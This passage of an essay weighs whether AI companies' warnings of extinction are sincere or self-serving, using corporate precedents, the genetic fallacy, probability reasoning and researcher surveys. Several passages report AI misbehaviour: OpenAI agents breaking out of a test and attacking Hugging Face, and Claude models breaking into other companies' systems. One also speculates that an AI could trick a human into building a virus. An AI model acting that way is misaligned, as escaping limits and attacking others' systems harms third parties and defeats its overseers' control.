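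DuPont changed its position in 1986. British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, the company's own scientists had concluded that growing production would cause serious losses, and strict American limits looked inevitable. The change also made commercial sense. American spray-can makers had given up CFCs in the 1970s, which left CFC producers with more factories than they needed, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research because nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

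DuPont wanted worldwide limits on CFCs, so that European producers could not take its customers, and it wanted the limits phased in slowly. The EPA favoured a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut by 2000. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

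One of DuPont's managers told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think there was little left to discuss, since the company had decided two years earlier that its future lay in substitutes. Greenpeace, in its hostile case study *Du Pont*, accuses the company of planning to control the market for them. DuPont told Congress that it helped advance the treaty's environmental goals, and both descriptions can be accurate.

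The treaty worked. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out, and INSEAD (2026), a business school, says that DuPont's decision contributed to the healing of the ozone layer that scientists documented about 30 years later. DuPont earned less from the phase-out than it had hoped. At the urging of environmental groups, Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and also restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. Electronics manufacturers, which had been buying the most profitable CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

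### Philip Morris and its regulator

American health officials reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry resisted for decades, but by the late 1990s its largest company, Philip Morris, wanted a regulator. In 1999 it was still fighting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in court while preparing internally for regulation, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. Philip Morris later backed a bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The bill failed in 2004, but Congress passed a version in 2009.

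*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a deal between Philip Morris and health groups that thought they could not win without it. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 were exempt from the approval required for new products. The FDA could reduce nicotine but could not eliminate it or ban cigarettes. States lost the power to set most product standards. Tobacco interests got three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee.

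As the market leader, Philip Morris stood to gain from almost any law that kept the market as it was. It also hoped to look respectable. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) cites the company's market research, in which 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. A 1998 company legal paper proposed that the government take over informing smokers about the risks, which could help the company in court.

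The law also did things that health campaigners had wanted for years. It banned fruit and sweet flavours (though not menthol), limited marketing to children and let states restrict advertising again. It required large picture warnings on packets, but cigarette companies sued, and smokers had still not seen the warnings thirteen years after the law passed. A court struck down the first set in 2012, and the companies were still winning delays to the second in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

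Glantz and colleagues opposed the deal partly because of a 1970 agreement between health groups and tobacco companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters had to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. Those messages disappeared too, although they were affecting viewers more than the advertisements were, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere. Glantz and colleagues cite the ban on smoking on aeroplanes, which the industry fought to the end, as an unequivocal success in Congress.

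### What separates the good rules from the bad

A defender of DuPont or Philip Morris could truthfully have said that scientists raised the alarm long before the company took it up. DuPont joined 12 years after the first warning, and Philip Morris more than 30 years after. Scientists also came first in every other case here except ethanol, where the subsidy came before the climate argument. We can't tell from the age of the cause which rule turned out well.

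Sincerity is not a much better guide to how a policy will turn out. The Navajo plaintiffs and the Sierra Club sold no coal, yet they helped win a clause that suited the producers of dirty coal. DuPont backed the most successful treaty of the group when its managers saw a chance of a large profit.

The details of the rules, and of the companies' business, explain more:

| Case | How the company stood to profit | What the rule prescribed | Result |
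|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers | Selling high-sulphur coal that might have lost its buyers | A percentage of sulphur to remove, whatever the coal | Lower emissions on official projections, at a disputed cost |
| Spotted owl | Selling timber while federal forests were closed | Where loggers could not cut | Unclear |
| Ethanol | Keeping a subsidy | A payment per gallon | The subsidy survived |
| Kyoto | Trading permits and selling gas | National limits, with trading | The United States never ratified it |
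| CFCs | Selling substitutes | A falling limit on production | The ozone layer is healing |
| Tobacco | Continuing to sell cigarettes | A regulator with limited powers, and exemptions for existing products | Mixed |

The ozone treaty limited the dangerous chemicals themselves and let customers replace them with anything else, including water. The scrubber clause, by contrast, required plants to remove a set share of the sulfur even if their coal was already clean. A company is a safer ally when it profits from ending a danger than when it profits while the danger continues. DuPont could profit only if CFCs went away, whereas Philip Morris needed people to keep smoking.

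It also mattered whether anyone kept campaigning after the company joined. Environmental groups accepted DuPont's help and then persuaded Congress to tax the company's windfall. The scrubber clause passed Congress with little scrutiny and improved only when the EPA had to defend it in public.

### How far the comparison carries

These six cases were all chosen because companies joined in, so the ban on smoking on aeroplanes would not have qualified. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies join moral causes, or how often rules fail when they do. Six cases are also too few to prove that details matter more than motives, but they are enough to show that an old cause and sincere advocates do not guarantee a good rule.

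Most of the companies took up their causes after scientists had measured the harm. Doctors had counted the lung cancers and inspectors could measure sulphur dioxide, but human extinction from AI is a forecast. The ozone case comes closest, because from 1974 to 1985 the danger was mainly a prediction from chemistry, though scientists expected a slow decline in ozone and did not foresee the hole. Once they had found it, governments could measure chlorine in the air and tighten the treaty as the results came in. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way, because if a law to prevent it works, the world will look much as it would have if the danger had never existed.

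DuPont also differs from the AI companies in that it stressed the uncertainty while the danger was uncertain. Kayser-Bril says threatened industries normally do this. He calls the AI companies' strategy "radically new" and says that even the nuclear industry "always minimized" the risk or scale of accidents at its reactors.

DuPont is a partial counterexample, because it did play up the danger of its own product. After committing to a phase-out, it began to emphasise the risks of delay. In 1991, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, its executives brought new Arctic measurements to the head of the EPA and encouraged him to speed up the timetable. But DuPont had already promised to stop making the product and had a replacement to sell, whereas frontier companies warn about systems they are still selling and improving.

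Philip Morris is a weaker counterexample, because it conceded late, and in mild terms, something that doctors already knew. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that the company told a Senate committee in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", and that its leaders saw advantages in admitting this after a legal settlement the next year.

Kayser-Bril gives no evidence for the claim about nuclear power, and "always" is too strong. In the 1950s American reactor builders told Congress that they could not go ahead unless the law limited what they would owe after a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the total at $560 million. The builders called such an accident extremely unlikely, and they did not tell the public that reactors might end civilisation. But they did use the possibility of a catastrophe to get legal protection from liability,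 which is what David Sacks suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting.

Kayser-Bril's claim holds in a narrower form, since none of these industries told the general public that the product it was still selling might destroy humanity. This could mean that AI executives have found a new trick, or it could reflect who founded the companies, because people who already feared cigarettes or coal smoke did not usually go into those businesses.

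## Whether origin or use shows if the risk is real

The chemists who warned about CFCs were right, although DuPont later profited from their warning. Many Victorian doctors believed just as honestly that foul air spread cholera, and manufacturers sold disinfectants to purify the air. But the doctors were wrong, because people were catching cholera from their water.

The warnings about AI could turn out like either of these. They began honestly and companies may be exploiting them now, but neither point establishes whether the warnings are true. Scott Alexander could be right about where the warnings came from, and David Sacks about what the companies want, without either having shown how dangerous the technology is.

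### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. In 1939 the German doctor Franz Müller published one of the first studies to link smoking with lung cancer. The Nazi government was campaigning against tobacco at the time, partly because of its ideas about racial health. Someone who rejected the link because the Nazis liked it would have been wrong, since smoking does cause lung cancer.

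A good origin proves no more than a bad one, because disinterested people make mistakes too.

A claim's origin matters when it is our only reason to believe the claim. If you learn that the man who drew your sailing chart never saw the coast, you no longer have any reason to trust the chart, though it might be right by luck. The news would hardly matter if you had already checked the chart against the shore. Similarly, a person who fears extinction only because Sam Altman says he does should care a lot about why Altman says it, but someone who has worked through Nick Bostrom's argument and found it sound can care much less.

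### Origin, function and content

In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche complained that historians find some use for punishment, such as revenge or deterrence, and then assume that people invented it for that use (second essay, section 12). He thought a thing's origin and its later usefulness lie "worlds apart", because whoever gains power over it gives it a new purpose. In the next section he listed about a dozen purposes that punishment had served, from deterring crime to mocking a beaten enemy.

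People who say the companies invented the warnings make the mistake Nietzsche described, because they infer the origin of the warnings from their usefulness to companies. Defenders of the warnings make the reverse mistake if they argue that the warnings cannot be a company tool now because they did not begin as one. But Nietzsche was writing about what things are for, so his point does not help us decide whether a belief is true.

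In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished between faulting a belief for its content (for example, the evidence doesn't support it), for its function (it helps maintain an unjust arrangement) and for its origin (people hold it from motives they could not admit to). Only a fault in the content bears directly on whether the belief is true.

The early record rebuts the charge that AI safety is a "psyop", because that charge is about its origin. But Kayser-Bril's complaint is about its function. He thinks talk of extinction helped companies weaken European law, which could be true whatever the origin of the warnings.

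Geuss's objection to a belief's origin is also subtler than the charge that the warnings were invented. A founder might have feared AI since 2013 partly because the fear made his own work seem the most important in history. The early date does not rule this out, because vanity could have influenced him before he had a company.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the content of the warnings. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. This is a fair objection to a forecast with no date, because it can never be proved wrong. But people can test some of the steps that would lead to extinction, though not the whole prediction.

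One such step is making a deadly virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a very capable AI might trick a human into building one. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that building a virus is hard because the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right. If it were easy, he argued, drug design would be easy too. Experiments with harmless microbes could show how much an AI helps with such work. Neither man's argument depends on whether Anthropic profits from the fear of viruses.

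### When a speaker's motive counts

Most people can't judge the virology themselves, so they rely on what others tell them. A speaker's motive counts against his claim when we rely on his word and he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. We call the risk real if advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control. An executive who profits from warnings would warn with probability 0.8 whether or not the risk is real. An outsider would warn with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. To see how much a warning should change our belief, we divide its probability if the risk is real by its probability if it is not, then multiply our initial odds that the risk is real by the result. A listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real has odds of 1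 to 9.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the risk is real | Probability if it is not | Odds multiplied by | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive warns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| The outsider warns | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| The outsider does not warn | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 5% |

The outsider's warning triples the odds that the risk is real. The executive's warning is not evidence either way, so the listener should stay at 10%. The listener should go below 10%, as some critics do, only if executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

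An early record of warnings makes it more likely that a founder is sincere, but a sincere person might give the same warnings whether or not the risk was real. If he became convinced as a student and nothing since could have changed his mind, his warnings today are very little evidence about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although according to Astral Codex Ten this could have cost him $2 million. His refusal is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right, because people have given up more than that for false beliefs.

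Some employees apply this test to themselves. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published twelve interviews. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

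A speaker's honesty matters less when others can check his evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. We can learn from this without trusting Altman, although OpenAI did choose the investigators. The incident supports one step in the argument for existential risk, that AI systems may act outside the limits people set, but it doesn't show that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

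The same test applies to executives who dismiss the risk, since some of them would profit if the public stayed calm.

### What AI researchers answered

Alexander cites the best attempt to ask a wider group, a survey of 1,580 researchers by Katja Grace's AI Impacts. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

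The main question was about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled to 10%, while the mean hardly changed. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried.

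Most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander, so they are more like the outsider in the example than the executive. The survey's organisers think it includes too few staff of frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Without a good sample of insiders, the survey can't support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Academics also have some stake in the matter, since they may get more grants if people think their field could transform the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

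Grace has worked on AI risk for many years, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer her survey. She responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. A large number of AI safety activists among the respondents therefore cannot explain the result.

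A self-selected crowd gives very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% before it began, though the question was slightly different.

Because of the low response rate in 2024, the survey still can't show what most researchers think. About 760 people gave a chance of 10% or more. If everyone who did not reply would have given a lower chance, those 760 would be just under 4% of the people AI Impacts contacted. If the others resembled those who answered, the share would be about half. Even the lower figure is hundreds of published researchers, which refutes the idea that only people with AI to sell are worried.

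The answers are also guesses about something that has never happened, and Grace sees little reason to think them highly reliable. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave 2098 as the date for the same chance of automating every occupation. Their answers about extinction varied less, with a median of 5% or 10% for each of three versions of the question in 2023.

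Other surveys may measure something different even when their headlines seem to confirm the 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years. That term meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, and humanity could survive either.

Few researchers seem to rank extinction as their greatest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks,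 at 26.8%. These results are compatible with a 10% chance of extinction, because someone who expects it in 2060, if at all, may worry more about what will happen by 2030.

The AI Impacts respondents did not agree on policy either. While 72% wanted more AI safety research, 34% were most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. So Amodei cannot claim that most of them favored slowing down.

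All these answers date from before the summer of 2026. The publication Cybernews ran a newer poll in October, but it had only 103 respondents. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% thought it not plausible at all. A "major risk" need not be existential, and the sample is too small to show that opinion has shifted.

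### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Alexander cites Hinton and Bengio as experts who don't work for a big company. That fits Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023. He left so that he could warn about the dangers freely, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote Google's products.

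Hinton has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 50%, according to Alexander. NDTV reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Bengio also turned to campaigning in 2023 and says that AI could be catastrophic.

Neither man does much to support the argument from early origin, because both raised the alarm long after Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and after the companies existed. But because they changed their minds late, their warnings are better evidence of the danger. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, and no longer did. He had known the field for decades without giving this warning, so he clearly would not have given it regardless of what he saw.

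But what he saw was faster progress in AI than he had expected, which is evidence about when such machines will arrive and only indirectly about whether people will be able to control them. LeCun watched the same progress with the same expertise and is not worried, so at least one of the three prizewinners is badly wrong.

### One source or many witnesses

Suppose three outsiders warn of the risk, each as informative as the one in the example. If they reached their views independently, a listener who starts at 10% should triple his odds three times, which takes him to 75%. If all three are repeating the same book, the second and third warnings add no evidence, and he should stop at 25%.

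Critics can argue that the AI witnesses are much closer to the second case. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from I. J. Good, through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, to Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper also says that the idea is influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and that predictions of doom shape which work the movement funds. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in 2015. If most of the people who now warn of extinction took the argument from these writers, the letters represent fewer independent opinions than the number of signatures suggests.

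The respondents who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have studied Bostrom, but they may have picked up the idea from films or newspapers, so they don't fully answer this objection. Their lack of thought is evidence that the survey wasn't activism, but it also makes the survey weaker as expert testimony, because somebody who has barely considered a question may say 5% when he means "probably not, but who knows".

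A shared source does not make the argument false, and thinking so would repeat the genetic fallacy. Most people who accept Pythagoras's theorem learned it from somebody else, but those who have worked through a proof can still vouch for it. A researcher who learned from Bostrom the argument that AI could cause extinction, looked hard for a mistake and found none adds evidence beyond Bostrom's word. We don't know from the survey how many respondents did this, so we cannot count their 1,580 answers as 1,580 separate pieces of evidence.

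### The Distraction Argument

The critics' reasoning needs testing too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct an argument that they find in a Nature editorial, in posts by the philosopher David Thorstad, and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. They call it the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, leads executives to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
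2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They grant that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. They note that executives have long dominated policy debates in many industries, and that academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They also doubt that paying more attention to one danger must mean paying less to another.

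Their evidence that companies do not steer discussion towards the future is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". But he was responding to a public embarrassment, so his response is little evidence of what a company prefers to discuss when it has a choice. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from telling regulators about risks. A company that uses warnings for its own ends would also want to control who gives them, so this example could just as easily support the critics.

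Their evidence on legislation is now out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which suggested that politicians were still addressing present harms. A year later he signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The reconstruction's first premise is also too strong as written. It is false if any of the four effects is missing, but a critic needs only one of them to show that some distraction occurs. Swoboda and colleagues examine the effects one by one and accept that some distraction is possible, so this problem does not undermine their evidence.

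One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They give reasons that readers can check, so his affiliation matters less than it would if we had to take their word. It is still a reason to look for examples they may have missed.

Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded completely, extinction would be as likely as before, though people might have good reason to talk about it less. Swoboda and colleagues are therefore right that the argument gives us no reason to discount the risk. It is harder to say whether it gives us a reason to spend less time on the risk, because even a true warning can take attention that people need for something else.

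The argument also leaves out the suspicion Sacks and LeCun hold, that companies want rules to keep competitors out. None of its four effects is such a rule. The executives in the argument want to regulate themselves, while those Sacks describes want a federal body to approve new models. A reader could accept every criticism that Swoboda and colleagues make and still agree with Sacks.

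## Whether warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies

A warning of extinction could help an AI company even if no legislature acts on it. Cal Newport thinks such warnings make the product sound powerful, and Kayser-Bril thinks they distract from the harm AI does now. A sincere warning that predates the company could still have either effect, so we have to examine the warnings' effects.

### Who warns

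If warnings are good advertising, we would expect other companies to copy them. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked whether they had. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company whom Lovely found saying so outright. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people.

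Lovely argued that if the warnings helped these companies, more of their leaders would give them. He also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one executive privately thought the warnings were bad for business.

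The two camps had changed little by late 2026. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman's reply to Amodei's September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's statement that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Huang was still complaining about alarmism in September. He left Nvidia in November, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a repost of a CBS report.

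| Company | By the end of 2024 | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman had warned of extinction, then grown more cheerful | Altman wanted to "pace the frontier" |
| Anthropic | Amodei had warned of extinction | Amodei called for slower progress |
| Google | DeepMind's leaders had warned of extinction | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind backed a testing body, according to David Sacks |
| xAI | Musk had warned since 2014 | Musk said Amodei was right |
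| Meta | Zuckerberg dismissed the fear | Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown |
| Microsoft | Nadella was not worried | The company bought Anthropic shares |
| Nvidia | Huang was not worried | Huang complained of alarmism, and the company bought Anthropic shares |

Critics can reply that the tactic benefits only companies that sell closed frontier models. The table fits this quite well. The first four companies sell such models, while Meta gives many of its models away and Nvidia sells chips, so it would lose orders if everyone trained models more slowly. But the table also fits the view that people who already took the danger seriously founded these companies. Musk, for example, was warning of it nine years before he founded xAI. Seven companies are too few to decide between the two explanations.

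A company can also profit from someone else's warnings. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A year later Microsoft, Nvidia and Google bought more shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Amodei's warnings make Anthropic more valuable, Nadella gains from them without frightening his own customers. His calm is therefore weaker evidence against the promotion theory than Lovely thought.

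### When they warn

Altman is a harder case for critics, because he stopped warning of extinction. He had warned of it in 2015 and signed the statement on it in May 2023. But in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", did not mention extinction, according to Lovely, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. OpenAI was selling closed frontier models throughout this period. If warnings reliably help such a company, Altman gave up that help while trying to raise billions.

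A critic could say that Altman warned of catastrophe while OpenAI needed attention and reassured people once it needed customers. That may be true, but if both alarm and calm count as self-serving, nothing Altman says could disprove the charge unless the critic says in advance which to expect.

Amodei's public emphasis has changed too. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he described how good the world could become if AI went well, partly because he had a reputation for gloom. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called a warning about AI's imminent risks. Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Quartz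 wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement".

All of these essays came close to large sums of money:

| Date | Statement | Money |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman is optimistic | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in October |
| October 2024 | Amodei is optimistic | Amazon promises Anthropic another $4 billion in November |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns of catastrophe | Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest two months earlier |
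| September 2026 | Amodei asks for slower progress | Anthropic sells shares to the public in November |
| September 2026 | Altman agrees with him | OpenAI puts off its own share sale |

The hosts of the *All-In* podcast noticed that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising, but so did Amodei's most cheerful essay. These companies raise money so often that nearly any statement will fall close to a deal. If a company closes a large deal every four months, a warning on any day of the year will fall within two months of one. Anthropic has made deals nearly that often. Business Standard reported that investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $350 billion two months later. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent regulators a draft of its listing papers, and it sold the shares in November.

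Better models could also explain the coincidence. A company whose AI can suddenly do much more will attract investors, and its chief executive will have more reason to be afraid. Amodei (2026) explains his own change of mind this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

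Even if this explanation is true, Amodei could still have chosen September because of the share sale. To show that he did, a critic would need something like the memo Enron's lobbyist sent from Kyoto, or at least a complete, dated list of Amodei's warnings showing that they were more frequent before deals than after them.

### What investors heard

Anthropic's share sale is a chance to see how the company talks about extinction to prospective investors. According to Khaleej Times, the founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price. A warning that raised the price by 1% would have made them about $1.5 billion richer.

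Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Nearly a third of its 335 pages are about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors can sue a company over a risk it left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Even so, Anthropic went further than usual. An earlier draft gave risks about 80 of 261 pages, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave them about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

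The prospectus was much milder in tone than Amodei's essays. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks it wanted to sound like a normal company with a big mission. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that one passage attributes the warning of catastrophe to researchers and policymakers. This is some evidence against Newport's theory. If talk of extinction makes investors pay more, Anthropic had good reason to emphasize it in the prospectus. Instead it told them that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had, which makes the product sound just as powerful without frightening anyone.

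A critic could answer that investors had read the essays anyway, so Anthropic could afford to be restrained in a legal document.

The warnings didn't stop people from buying Anthropic's shares. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, 19 November. These figures come from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a report by NPR, which receives money from Anthropic. Counting the founders' shares, the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO.

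But we can't tell from this whether the warnings helped. Investors had other reasons to buy, including Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in six months. Their estimates of the company's value had also changed before the sale, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that possible buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, at $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, thought the warnings could put buyers off. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path", because misbehaving models might limit the company's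 growth.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give two groups of investors the same accounts, add the founder's warnings for one group only, and ask both what they would pay. If the group that read the warnings offered more, Newport would have good evidence for his claim.

### What customers might be buying

Customers may respond differently from investors. In December 2025 Amodei said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that the same qualities are needed to avoid disaster. If he is right, a reputation for safety brings in sales.

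This benefit is different from the one Newport describes. A bank that buys Claude because it follows instructions doesn't need to believe that AI could kill everyone. But the more its directors hear that AI is dangerous, the more they may be willing to pay for a supplier known to be careful. Anthropic could therefore gain from a warning that Huang or Zuckerberg would find only damaging.

The reputation can also hurt the company. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that its brand and business could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that has told customers to worry about runaway AI looks worse than its rivals would when its models break into other companies' systems, as Claude models did.

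The warnings also have political drawbacks for the companies. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic says its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment when it bids for government work. Companies tend to exaggerate such risks in a prospectus, for the reason Ritter's remark suggests, but some are real. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That label resulted from a different principle, so it shouldn't count as a drawback of warning about extinction.

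### Pauses, resignations and a dropped promise

The companies' defenders often point to what the companies have given up. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, or a "costly signal", if an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. So for each sacrifice we have to ask who made it, and whether someone who didn't fear extinction would have made it too.

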